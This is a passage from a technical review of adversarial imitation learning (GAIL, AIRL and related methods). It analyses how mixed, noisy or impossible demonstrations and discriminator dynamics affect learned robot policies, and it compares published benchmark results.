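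Ghasemipour and colleagues compared AIRL with FAIRL, a variant they built to minimise the forward divergence, on four simulated robots. With four expert trajectories on the four-legged Ant robot, AIRL scored 6,024, FAIRL 6,607 and behavioural cloning 82. Both adversarial methods beat cloning by a wide margin across the tests, and the researchers attribute this to the methods matching the expert's states as well as its actions. They concluded that their results neither supported nor ruled out an advantage for mode-seeking, and that a proper test would need experts with several modes of behaviour.

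*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) gives the mode-seeking property of the reverse divergence as one reason for minimising it. This choice is reasonable when the demonstrators differ in style, but if they differ in skill, there must also be some reason to expect the learner to find the better mode.

### One second-rate demonstrator

If all the demonstrations come from one demonstrator who consistently performs poorly, the data contain no expert mode, and a perfect imitator gets the demonstrator's return, J_N. Wu and colleagues describe this as a weakness of GAIL, because the learned policy will be non-optimal if the demonstrations are.

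The driver who always brakes too late never demonstrates braking on time. In the 60/40 example, the good action did appear in the data, so a policy that rarely used it was rewarded for using it more. Braking on time, however, has zero density under p, so an ideal discriminator gives it a reward of log(1 + 0) = 0, the lowest GAIL can assign. Training therefore discourages the better action even if the learner discovers it by chance.

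The training statistics would not show the problem, because a learner that matches the late-braking driver ends with the same discriminator outputs, objective value and rewards as one that matches a flawless driver. To tell the two apart, a developer has to measure task performance or ask someone who knows how the car should be driven.

AIRL also learns a reward, which a developer could use to train a new policy. Fu and colleagues show that in the simplest version of their method, the function learned at the optimum is the log probability of the demonstrator's action, log π(a|s). For the 60/40 data, this gives −0.51 for the good action and −0.92 for the bad one. A new policy trained only to maximise that reward would always choose the good action and would outperform the demonstrations, because the good action happened to be more common. For the driver who always brakes late, the same calculation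 gives the highest reward to braking late.

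## How imperfect demonstrations upset the contest between policy and discriminator

A policy copies the mistakes in its demonstrations only if training makes it match the demonstrations. Whether any policy can do so depends on what went wrong with them. If they mix good and bad behaviour carried out in the learner's own environment, some policy can match them, so the contest between policy and discriminator can reach an equilibrium. If a faulty sensor altered the records, there may be no such policy, and the discriminator can then use a difference between the records and the policy's behaviour that the policy can never remove.

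Adversarial training often fails even with flawless demonstrations. *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls GAIL's training "notoriously brittle and unstable" without attributing this to the data. A failed run on imperfect demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrations caused the failure.

### When the demonstrations are a mixture

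A policy can reproduce a mixture of expert and novice behaviour, so nothing about the data prevents it from settling on behaviour that matches the demonstrations, including their mistakes.

The discriminator does not filter out the mistakes, because training gives every demonstration the label 1, whoever produced it.

Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested GAIL's discriminator on simulated running tasks. They took equal amounts of data from one optimal policy and three worse ones. During training, they recorded how often the discriminator classified the optimal demonstrations as positive and the others as negative. Its accuracy was high on the optimal demonstrations but generally low on the others, which means it often classified the worse demonstrations as positive too.

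The discriminator was trained to accept all the demonstrations, so rejecting the bad ones would have raised its training loss. Its low accuracy on them therefore doesn't show that it was badly trained. Its high accuracy on the good ones is more surprising, because its output would have been close to 1/2 for both groups if the policy had matched the data. Either the policy still differed substantially from the mix of good and bad demonstrations, or the discriminator had memorised them.

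Before the policy matches the mixture, the discriminator can score the expert's pairs above the novice's by accident. Suppose an expert pair and a novice pair are equally common in the data, and a half-trained policy already behaves much like the novice. If the policy produces the novice's pair as often as it appears in the data, D* is 0.5 for that pair. If it produces the expert's pair a tenth as often, D* is 0.91 for that one. This gap arises because the policy can't yet imitate the expert well, and it fades as the policy improves. Wang and colleagues, who weight demonstrations, estimate the weights only early in training. They argue that the discriminator easily beats the policy at that stage and is therefore a fair approximation of the ideal discriminator.

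### When no policy could have produced the data

Suppose 90% of the pairs come from a good expert, and the other 10% are glitches in which a sensor reported a position outside the room. No policy can visit those positions, so a policy gets closest to the data by behaving exactly like the expert. On the expert's pairs, p is then 0.9 times p_θ, and the ideal reward for each pair is log(1 + 0.9), or about 0.64.

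Because this reward is flat, it does not push the policy away from the expert's behaviour. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at 0.036 instead of falling to zero, and the discriminator can always identify the impossible records, but the policy is never rewarded for states it cannot reach. In theory, therefore, it does less harm for 10% of the records to be impossible than for 10% to be real mistakes, which the policy would copy.

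Imperfect demonstrations may do more harm in practice, because a neural network tends to give similar outputs to similar inputs. A discriminator that outputs nearly 1 just outside the wall may also output a high value just inside it, and the policy would then get extra reward for staying close to the wall. AIRL has a separate problem because its ideal reward on the expert's pairs is log 0.9, or about −0.11 per step, instead of the zero that clean data would give. If episodes can end early, a policy can avoid this small penalty by ending them early.

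Noise on every record is much worse than noise on only some. Suppose the recorded state of a robot arm includes both its joint angles and the position of its hand. The angles determine the hand's position, so every state in the simulator obeys an exact relation between the two. Independent sensor noise breaks that relation in every demonstration. A discriminator that checks the relation can then separate the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour perfectly, however well the policy acts.

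The ideal discriminator then outputs 0 for every pair that the policy produces, so GAIL's reward is log(1 + 0) = 0 everywhere. The divergence from the data is log 2, its maximum, for every policy. Training can't reduce it, because even an expert policy does no better than a random one. The discriminator can separate the policy's pairs from the data because the noise affects only the demonstrations. If the same noise also affected the policy's states, the separation would disappear.

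Data can also be impossible when every single record is possible. Suppose each trip has two steps, a turn at the junction and then a drive along the left or right road. The driver turns left 80% of the time, but a faulty position sensor logs half of the drives on the left road as drives on the right one. The data then contain 80% left turns and only 40% left-road drives, and no policy can produce both figures. The policy with the lowest divergence turns left about 61% of the time:

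| Pair | Share of that step in the data | Share under the policy | Ideal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 80% | 61% | 0.84 |
| Drive on the left road | 40% | 61% | 0.50 |
| Turn right | 20% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Drive on the right road | 60% | 39% | 0.93 |

Each route earns a total of 1.34, so the policy gains nothing by changing how often it takes each one. The contest has settled, although the discriminator never outputs 1/2. A fault in the recorded positions has changed how often the learner turns left, even though the turns themselves were recorded accurately.

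### When the discriminator gets too far ahead

Perfect separation also occurs without faulty sensors. At the start of training, the policy behaves almost at random and rarely does anything found in the demonstrations, so the discriminator soon finds a rule that separates the two. If it becomes confident before the policy has improved, it gives nearly all of the policy's pairs an output close to 0. The effect on the policy depends on the formula that turns this output into a reward:

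| Discriminator output | GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D) | AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −4.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

When the discriminator scores one state-action pair at 0.01 and another at 0.001, it rates the first as ten times more likely to be a demonstration. GAIL's reward for the two differs by only 0.009, while AIRL's differs by 2.3. As the score approaches 0, GAIL's reward flattens out and AIRL's becomes large and negative. Both rewards grow without limit as the score approaches 1.

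Researchers in image generation call this problem a vanishing gradient, because the generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output. In imitation learning, the policy usually learns by comparing the rewards of actions it has tried, so the equivalent problem is a reward that barely varies. If every step of a fixed-length episode earns the same reward, no action is better than any other and the expected policy gradient is zero.

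Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, tested how easily this separation arises. They used 74 motion clips to teach a simulated humanoid to walk with adversarial motion priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL that compares state transitions. After 0.5, 2 and 5 million training samples, they paused the policy's training and retrained the discriminator. It reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations, and its outputs on the policy's motions dropped rapidly towards zero.

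The experimenters had not added any mistakes to the clips. They explain the result with theorems by Arjovsky and Bottou, which show that a perfect discriminator exists when two distributions do not overlap or when each occupies only a thin slice of the input space. Physical motion meets the second condition, since a body's joints can't take arbitrary combinations of positions and speeds. A finite data set also makes separation easier, because a large enough network can memorise the recorded points.

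In a second experiment, Diwan and colleagues kept training the discriminator but held the policy fixed. The rewards varied widely between runs of the same behaviour, though less so when the policy had been trained for longer. Diwan and colleagues suggest that a policy update can lead the humanoid into states that neither the demonstrations nor its earlier behaviour covered, where the discriminator's output is arbitrary.

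Despite these defects, AMP learned to walk. Diwan and colleagues compared it with their own method, which replaces the discriminator with a reward that is learned in advance and doesn't depend on the policy. AMP's average pose error was equal to or lower than their method's on five of the six basic motions. They leave open why adversarial training works as well as it does, but suggest that constantly changing inputs may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect. Their retraining test shows what a discriminator can do when the policy stops changing, which GAIL's alternating updates do not allow.

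A discriminator can also separate the expert's behaviour from the policy's well and still give the policy poor feedback. *GLARE* (2026), which uses adversarial rewards to forecast social interactions, defines a reward margin as the score of the real human continuation minus the highest score among the generated alternatives. A large margin shows that the discriminator recognises the human continuation, but not that its scores rank the alternatives usefully. The researchers chose a discriminator with 3 billion parameters over one with 7 billion because the larger one's training loss fell faster and further. They caution that the loss curves don't measure the quality of the policy's updates.

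### When the reward explodes

When the discriminator's output is close to 1 on one of the policy's own pairs, the policy receives a very large reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that discriminators are commonly overconfident early in training, and warn that an overconfident discriminator can give poor behaviour scores close to 1.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that GAIL can fail even when the demonstrations are clean. They trained it on a million state-action pairs from a strong policy for each of three simulated tasks, and repeated each experiment 11 times. Three of their versions used deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state apart from noise added for exploration. On average, over 36% of these runs failed. Two versions with stochastic policies converged every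 time but took roughly ten times as long.

This happens because of the ratio p/p_θ. If a policy chooses a continuous action from a bell curve with width σ, and the expert's action is a distance d from the centre, the logarithm of the ratio contains the term d²/(2σ²). For d = 0.5, this term is 2 when σ is 0.25 and 50 when σ is 0.05. The slope used in the policy gradient, d/σ², rises from 8 to 200. As the curve narrows towards a deterministic policy, any remaining disagreement with the expert produces a very large update.

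Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove that, as σ shrinks to zero, the gradient tends to infinity with at least the probability of such a disagreement. Their remedy, capping the reward at 5, greatly reduced the number of failures. With an ideal discriminator, the cap affects only pairs at least 147 times as common in the data as in the policy's behaviour, so it leaves most of the reward unchanged.

They also theorize that AIRL's reward is more stable than GAIL's because it exceeds any given cap over a smaller range of discriminator outputs (D), which they take to mean fewer explosions. But with a cap of 5, GAIL's reward is too high when D is above 0.99326, and AIRL's when D is above 0.99331. That shrinks the range by less than 1%, so any large gain in stability probably has another cause.

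An explosion can therefore occur without bad demonstrations, but they affect which actions receive the large rewards. With clean data, these are actions that the expert takes and the policy rarely tries. If the data also includes novice demonstrations, a large reward can go to a novice's mistake that the policy has almost stopped making. In the 60/40 example, the mistake earned 3.71 once the policy made it only 1% of the time.

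### When the reward is too flat

Limiting the discriminator's training can keep it from getting ahead of the policy, but the resulting reward may be too weak to learn from. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026), a benchmark based on the table game Klask, may be an example. Each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal, and also loses the round if their peg falls into their own goal. The policy receives the positions and velocities of the ball and both pegs and outputs a velocity for its own peg.

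The benchmark's expert is imperfect. It won 61.8% of its games against a baseline opponent but only 10% against a recreational human player, and its shots missed their targets by 0.5 to 1.5 cm. Sohm and colleagues trained GAIL for about 5 million steps with several safeguards, one of which froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's behaviour exceeded 0.75.

The policy played poorly, drifting passively towards the centre of its area, even though training looked healthy. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of random guessing, and its accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%. Against a copy of itself, the policy scored 0.116 goals per episode, compared with 0.102 for behavioural cloning, but 20% of its episodes ended with a peg in a goal, compared with 16% for cloning.

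The researchers tested what the discriminator had learned by varying only the distance between peg and ball in recorded expert states. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had learned that experts stay close to the ball. But its logit, log(D/(1 − D)), ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, equivalent to outputs between 0.50 and 0.52. GAIL's usual reward would be about 0.74 at the best position and 0.69 at the worst.

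Sohm and colleagues warn against concluding that this flat reward caused the passive play, although it could have. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while GAIL's policy could command up to 1.0 and used that maximum on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone. If so, the test with the ball does little to explain why the policy failed. The researchers also trained only one GAIL policy, so their error bars measure variation between games, not between training runs.

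Given the speed gap, an ideal discriminator would have recognised nearly all of the policy's commands as too fast, and its accuracy would have been close to 100%. The actual accuracy of 55% to 60% suggests that the discriminator was far from ideal, perhaps because of the freezing rule. Its outputs were near 1/2 because it discriminated poorly, not because the policy had matched the expert.

The policy could also have reached the target by learning to send slower commands. *KlaskTron-IL* therefore reports a contest that failed with a somewhat imperfect expert, but it provides no evidence that the expert's mistakes caused the failure. Testing that would require comparing the results with those from a better expert under the same speed limits.

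### When training oscillates

Even an accurate discriminator can make the policy oscillate, because each update changes the reward that the next one uses. At the junction where a competent driver turns left 80% of the time, a policy that fully maximised its reward in every round would alternate between always turning left and always turning right, because the turn it didn't make in the previous round would earn more. It would never settle at 80%, even with perfect demonstrations.

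Small policy updates reduce this overshooting but don't guarantee convergence. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) describes GAIL's training with differential equations for the discriminator and policy. In this model, training with GAIL's entropy term would not stay at the desired state, where the policy equals the expert's and D is 1/2 everywhere. The discriminator would stay still, but the policy would drift away because the entropy term continues to favour randomness. Without that term, the desired state is an equilibrium.

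This result assumes perfect expert data and unlimited capacity, so flawed data cannot be the cause. It proves only that if GAIL converges, it converges to a policy other than the expert's. It does not prove that GAIL oscillates, because training could still converge to a slightly more random policy.

To stabilize training, Luo and colleagues add a penalty, (k/2)(D − 1/2)², that pulls the discriminator's output towards 1/2. They prove that a version of their method converges if it starts close enough to the desired state, but only for a simplified one-step problem. The proof also relies on a correction to the policy's objective that requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner doesn't have. The practical method, C-GAIL, omits that correction and has no convergence guarantee.

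C-GAIL nevertheless worked well in tests. On Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, ordinary GAIL had an average return of 2,087 with a standard deviation of 187. C-GAIL raised the average to 2,411, about the same as the expert's 2,408, and cut the standard deviation to 21. Adding the penalty to a more sample-efficient version of GAIL reduced the range of oscillation on Ant about tenfold and made training on Hopper, a one-legged robot, converge five times faster.

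Since the practical method still has the drift that the theorem describes, these gains probably come from slowing the discriminator's swings. They also suggest how much the contest alone can reduce return. With expert demonstrations, ordinary GAIL fell about 13% short of the expert's return on Ant, and a change to the discriminator's loss function recovered the difference. On the other four tasks, ordinary GAIL fell short by 5% or less.

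Neither Luo and colleagues nor Wang, Zhu and colleagues varied the quality of the demonstrations, so their experiments can't show how much more instability bad data would cause. If the policy can reproduce the mixture of demonstrations, there is no obvious reason to expect more instability, because the contest is the same kind with a different target. Demonstrations the policy can't reproduce could add instability, because a discriminator that can separate its two classes perfectly can always reduce its loss by becoming more confident. Its outputs then keep moving towards 0 and 1, and the rewards change with them.

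### Regularising the discriminator

The penalty in C-GAIL is one form of regularisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator can distinguish the policy from the data. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit the information it receives. An encoder turns each input x into a random code z, and the discriminator sees only the code. Training keeps the average divergence between the encoder's output distribution E(z|x) and a fixed bell curve r(z) below a limit I_c:

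E[ KL( E(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ] ≤ I_c

The left-hand side is an upper bound on how much information the code carries about the input. Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit, so a limit below that rules out perfect discrimination. Peng and colleagues set the limit to 0.5, which in natural-logarithm units caps the accuracy of any classifier that uses the random codes at about 95%. The algorithm adjusts the strength of the constraint during training to stay near the limit.

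Another common choice is a gradient penalty, a loss term that penalizes the squared slope of the discriminator's output with respect to its input. This discourages abrupt changes in the output between similar pairs. Peng and colleagues consider the penalty and the bottleneck complementary, since the bottleneck helps against vanishing gradients and the penalty against exploding ones.

They tested both on a simulated humanoid that had to imitate a single motion-capture clip of a human actor. The numbers are average errors in the joint angles, in radians:

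| Motion | GAIL | GAIL with gradient penalty | GAIL with bottleneck | GAIL with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The bottleneck reduced the error on every motion, and by more than half on all but running, which GAIL already handled well. Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs helped less on most motions, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the network learning to make that noise negligible. Regularising with a fixed, strong constraint made the policy learn faster at first but end up worse.

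These techniques stabilise training without changing the policy it should converge to. When the policy matches the data, no classifier can beat chance, so the best regularised discriminator also outputs 1/2 everywhere. This constant output has zero gradient, needs no information about the input and incurs no C-GAIL penalty, so regularisation doesn't push a matching policy away from the data. Too much regularisation, however, can let the policy stop early, at a distribution that the weakened discriminator can't distinguish from the data.

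If the data are a mixture, the preserved target still contains the novice's mistakes. In the 60/40 example, a policy that acts well 80% of the time receives 0.54 more reward for the mistake than for the good action. C-GAIL's penalty with k = 1 reduces that difference to 0.42, so the policy still moves back towards the mistake, but with a weaker incentive.

When the policy cannot reproduce the demonstrations, the argument that regularisation leaves the target unchanged no longer holds, because the discriminator's best output is not 1/2 everywhere and the regularisation stays active. A gradient penalty may still help if sensor noise is small, because detecting the noise requires a discriminator whose output changes sharply between nearly identical states, and the penalty discourages such changes. An information bottleneck offers less protection, since the encoder learns to keep whatever best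 separates expert data from policy data. If noise is the most reliable difference between them, the encoder may use its limited capacity to represent the noise and discard differences in behaviour.

Lai and colleagues replace the usual discriminator with one built on a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from data. They compare the model's error on a pair labelled as a demonstration with its error on the same pair labelled as the policy's behaviour. D moves towards 1 as the second error grows relative to the first. They train the policy with AIRL's formula, which turns D back into the difference between the two errors. This reward has no fixed upper limit, so although they present D's bounded range as an advantage, any added stability has to come from the smoothness of the diffusion model's errors.

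A less confident discriminator does not guarantee a better policy. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies on a teacher's recorded trajectories, reduced discriminator saturation by combining simpler inputs, AIRL's reward, weight decay and replay of earlier data. Discriminator accuracy fell to about 0.78, but the policy succeeded in only 26.2% of evaluation attempts, close to its level before adversarial training. Because the experiment changed four things at once, it doesn't isolate the remaining problem, which could be the reward or how the policy learned from it.

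The same project trained a policy on purely random rewards. That policy's success rate peaked at 42% during training, higher than the final evaluation scores of the policies that learned from a discriminator. The figures are not directly comparable, because actions were randomly sampled during training but deterministic during evaluation. Still, a temporary peak in a training curve is poor evidence that a discriminator's reward, or a change to it, has worked.

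## How much performance standard methods lose

A policy that perfectly matches mixed demonstrations earns the average return of its data, α J_E + (1 − α) J_N. Real training rarely achieves a perfect match, so measuring the actual loss requires experiments. The most direct test is to train the same unmodified learner on good data and on flawed data, then compare the true returns. Pan and colleagues did this in 2026, and GAIL's return fell far more than the formula predicts.

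### GAIL with and without the weak demonstrations

Pan and colleagues used four robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo: the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the snake-like Swimmer, and Ant. They trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and used copies saved late in training as experts and copies saved early as weak policies. Across the six simulated demonstrators, the share of expert data averaged 50% in one test and 10% in the other.

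The researchers trained GAIL once on all 30,000 pairs and once on only those that came from the expert. The returns below are averages over five runs, using the last five saved policies from each:

| Robot and average expert share | Expert policy | Weak policy | Data average | GAIL, expert pairs only | GAIL, all pairs | Cloning, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 50% | 6,766 | 1,266 | 4,016 | 5,660 | 1,387 | 1,342 |
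| HalfCheetah, 50% | 15,948 | 4,030 | 9,989 | 9,278 | 3,036 | 2,318 |
| Swimmer, 50% | 340 | 42 | 191 | 294 | 77 | 21 |
| Walker2d, 50% | 5,639 | 554 | 3,097 | 3,703 | 949 | 308 |
| Ant, 10% | 6,766 | 1,266 | 1,816 | 5,542 | 1,440 | 1,473 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 15,948 | 4,030 | 5,222 | 9,194 | 3,163 | 3,754 |
| Swimmer, 10% | 340 | 42 | 71 | 244 | 37 | 28 |
| Walker2d, 10% | 5,639 | 554 | 1,063 | 3,533 | 738 | 437 |

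In each row, both GAIL runs had the same expert pairs, and one also had the weak pairs. Adding the weak pairs cut GAIL's return by 67% to 75% in the 50% test and by 66% to 85% in the 10% test. The Ant result is worse than it looks because the robot earns a point for every step it stays upright, so standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps would score about 1,000.

A shortage of expert data doesn't explain the drop. The expert-only runs used 15,000 pairs in the 50% test and 3,000 in the 10% test, yet their returns differed by 5% or less on three robots and by 17% on Swimmer. GAIL learned reasonably well from 3,000 expert pairs alone, but not from 15,000 expert pairs mixed with 15,000 weak ones.

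Behavioural cloning did worse than GAIL on all four robots in the 50% test, but better on Ant and HalfCheetah in the 10% test. Its scores also depended heavily on when training stopped. On Swimmer in the 50% test, the best cloned policies averaged 329, close to the expert's 340, while the last five averaged 21. Picking the best policy requires the true reward. On the other three robots, even the best cloned policies scored no more than about half the demonstrations' average score.

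### Why GAIL fell below the average of its data

When trained on all the pairs, GAIL scored below the data average in all eight rows. In the 50% test, a policy that matched its data would close half the gap between the weak policy and the expert, but GAIL closed at most 12% of that gap. On HalfCheetah it scored below the weak policy, although its results varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

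Part of the discrepancy may come from how Pan and colleagues calculated the data average. They averaged the two policies' returns, weighted by expert share, so the figure for Ant is (6,766 + 1,266)/2 = 4,016. This is the right prediction only if expert and weak episodes are equally long. A weak Walker2d policy may fall over early. If its episodes lasted 200 steps and the expert's lasted 1,000, a data set with equal numbers of pairs would contain five weak episodes for every expert one. The average return per episode would then be about 1,400 instead of 3,097, and GAIL's 949 would be less surprising. But GAIL also earned less than half the data average on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, where episodes always run to full length.

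GAIL also falls short of the expert even with good data. In the 50% test, runs trained only on expert pairs reached 58% to 86% of the expert's return. We can allow for this by replacing the expert's return in the formula with GAIL's expert-only score, which lowers the prediction from 4,016 to 3,463 for Ant and from 9,989 to 6,654 for HalfCheetah. GAIL's actual returns on the four robots were only 40% to 46% of the adjusted predictions, so the weak pairs seem to have disrupted training as well as giving the policy worse behaviour to copy.

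The policy learning rate may have contributed. Every learner that practised in the simulator used the same SAC settings, including a policy learning rate of 0.002. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices and found that policy learning rates of 0.0001 to 0.0003 worked best. The rate used here was at least six times higher, which could make training unstable. However, GAIL did much better with the same rate when trained on the expert pairs alone, so the rate could be responsible only if mixed data make training more sensitive to it.

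GAIL's return on Ant and HalfCheetah hardly changed with the share of expert pairs in the data. It was slightly higher with 10% expert pairs than with 50%, even though the data's average return was about half as large at 10%. GAIL therefore seems to have gained almost nothing from the expert's demonstrations.

The learner may have got stuck imitating the weak policy. That policy was saved early in SAC training, so a new SAC learner could plausibly reach similar behaviour long before it reaches the expert's. In the 50% test, a learner that exactly matched the weak policy would produce each weak pair twice as often as it appears in the data, so the ideal reward would be log(1 + 0.5), or about 0.41 per step. The expert's way of running would earn more, but movements halfway between the two appear in neither set of demonstrations and would earn almost nothing. A policy that changes in small steps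 would have to pass through this low-reward region to reach the expert's behaviour.

Another possible cause is that the policy learned a poor compromise between the two ways of running, because SAC normally draws each action from a single bell curve. Pan and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a run of GAIL trained on the weak pairs alone, which would help to test these explanations. A similar return from that run would suggest that the original learner had settled on the weak behaviour.

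### Results for methods designed to handle bad data

Pan and colleagues also tested three earlier methods for imperfect demonstrations. WGAIL, from Wang, Xu and colleagues, weights the demonstrations by estimated quality. RIL-Co, from Tangkaratt and colleagues' 2020 paper, tries to identify the non-expert pairs during training. ILEED is Beliaev and colleagues' method for estimating each demonstrator's skill. LEOS-IL is Pan and colleagues' own method, which scores every pair. These are the returns in the 50% test:

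| Robot | GAIL | WGAIL | RIL-Co | ILEED | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,387 | 1,744 | 102 | 1,428 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,036 | 4,336 | 1,632 | 1,526 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 77 | 116 | 29 | 17 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 949 | 665 | 1,187 | 440 | 3,959 |

WGAIL beat plain GAIL on three robots, while RIL-Co and ILEED each beat plain GAIL on only one. LEOS-IL scored at least twice as high as any of the others.

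The test suited LEOS-IL better than its rivals because the data lacked both the expert majority that RIL-Co requires and the random mistakes that ILEED assumes. Pan and colleagues also set one of LEOS-IL's parameters to the true average expert share, which a user would not normally know. The results for plain GAIL are more convincing because its drop in performance can be measured against its own score on the expert pairs.

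### Returns as the share of bad data rises

RIL-Co performed much better when its creators, Tangkaratt and colleagues, tested it in 2020. They ran five trials of each method on four simulated robots, using data sets in which 0%, 9%, 20%, 33% or 43% of the pairs came from non-experts. Experts therefore supplied most of the pairs in every data set, unlike in Pan and colleagues' tests.

With 0% or 9% bad pairs, GAIL performed about as well as any other method. With 20% or more, RIL-Co performed best and GAIL clearly deteriorated. As a rough estimate from the return formula, a policy that matched the data would lose only 6% to 8% of the expert's return with 9% bad pairs and 29% to 40% with 43%, if the five weaker policies contributed equally. The smaller loss would be hard to detect in five trials. Tangkaratt and colleagues write that the rival methods failed to learn as noise increased, which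 suggests larger losses than this estimate.

Changing the distance measure did not help. Tangkaratt and colleagues tested a Wasserstein version of GAIL and the forward-divergence method FAIRL, and neither performed well on the noisier data sets. The Wasserstein version did very poorly on Walker2d and Ant even with perfect demonstrations, perhaps because its loss has no lower limit and lets the discriminator's outputs grow very large. Every discriminator had a gradient penalty, which did not prevent the decline either.

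That experiment didn't include AIRL, but an earlier one in the *VILD* paper did. Tangkaratt and colleagues used demonstrators who added different amounts of Gaussian noise to their actions. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 341, GAIL 551, and VILD, the researchers' own method, 4,559. On Ant, AIRL scored 1,417, GAIL 209, and VILD 3,719. Neither AIRL nor GAIL was consistently better, and both scored far below VILD, which was designed for that kind of noise.

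Behavioural cloning also does better when more of its data is good. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026), its success rate on a sweeping task was 53% when 23% of the training samples came from an expert, and 95% when 84% did. On a box-closing task, its success rate rose from 50% to 85% as the share of expert samples rose from 33% to 87%.

### When learners match or beat the data average

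Standard methods sometimes match or beat the average return of their demonstrations. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) describes AIRL performing well early in training and then settling at the average return of all the demonstrations. The theory predicts this for a policy that first picks up some good behaviour and ends up matching all the demonstrations. In a Swimmer experiment in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (2021), GAIL learned the optimal policy once the share of perfect demonstrations was high enough. The formula still predicts a small loss in that case.

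GAIL can even outperform its demonstrations. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, collected 100 demonstrations of each of five simulated tasks from a single suboptimal policy per task. They also recorded non-expert people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently. The first column of returns gives the average for demonstrations they held back from training:

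| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | AIRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 116 | 70 | 15 | 200 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 164 | −416 | 256 |
| Hopper | 858 | 671 | 11 | 601 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,283 | 768 | 1,595 |
| Walker2d | 891 | 526 | −3 | 489 |
| Lunar Lander, human players | 173 | −75 | −197 | −254 |

With simulated demonstrators, GAIL beat the demonstrations' average score on three of the five tasks. On pole balancing and HalfCheetah, it also beat the best of the 100 demonstrations, which scored 194 and 1,483 respectively.

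A policy that exactly matched its data couldn't do this, so GAIL must have departed from the data in a helpful way. This may be because these demonstrations contained one policy's scattered errors, while Pan and colleagues' data contained two distinct ways of moving. A learner that reproduces a noisy demonstrator's typical action with less variation can remove some of the errors. A simpler explanation for pole balancing is that the task gives a point for each step the pole stays up and GAIL's reward is never negative, so keeping the pole up longer earns more under both.

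The sign of AIRL's reward, which can favour ending episodes early, may also explain its results. AIRL did badly on every task where a fall or crash ends the episode, but beat the demonstrations on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length. However, AIRL outperformed GAIL on Ant in the *VILD* experiment, which doesn't fit this pattern, so the sign can't be the only factor.

Orsini and colleagues tested this effect more directly. They added an "absorbing state", a dummy state in which a finished episode continues, so that the policy gains nothing by changing the episode's length. GAIL's reward did much better than AIRL's on tasks with variable-length episodes when this state was absent, but once it was added, AIRL's reward performed best on every task with machine-generated demonstrations. A comparison of GAIL and AIRL on bad data can therefore measure the effect of episode length instead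 of how each method handles mistakes.

Shah and colleagues were also comparing other methods against their own, with three runs per result and little tuning. They varied demonstration quality by removing the best or worst 10% to 40% of the demonstrations, and included AIRL in that test. But AIRL had failed on four of the five tasks with the full data, so its results there are weak evidence about the effect of demonstration quality.

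### Human demonstrations

All the demonstrations in Pan and colleagues' tests and in the 2020 noise experiment came from saved policies. Human demonstrations may be harder to learn from, even when their average return is higher. In Shah and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiments, the human players averaged 173 and the simulated demonstrator averaged 113, but GAIL scored −254 when trained on the human data and 256 when trained on the simulated data. The human test used the game's continuous controls, which may have made it harder.

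Orsini and colleagues compared human and machine demonstrations on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand. AIRL's reward worked best with the machine demonstrations, while GAIL's worked best with the human ones. Learning from the human demonstrations also needed smaller discriminators and more regularisation. It improved when the discriminator received only states, although including actions had helped on most tasks with machine demonstrations.

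People often pause before acting, so the most common recorded action in a state may be to do nothing. The human demonstrators also chose when to stop, while the learner always had to continue for exactly 200 steps. It may therefore have been impossible for any policy to match their data. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's reward worked better because the Jensen-Shannon divergence has an upper limit, while AIRL's reverse KL divergence becomes infinite if the policy visits a state the humans never visited.

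These results come from only two tasks, and Orsini and colleagues did not vary the quality of the human data. Some of the hammering demonstrations had low returns and were probably failures, so the effects of human style are hard to separate from those of poor quality. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to assume that a ranking of methods based on simulated demonstrators will hold for human ones.

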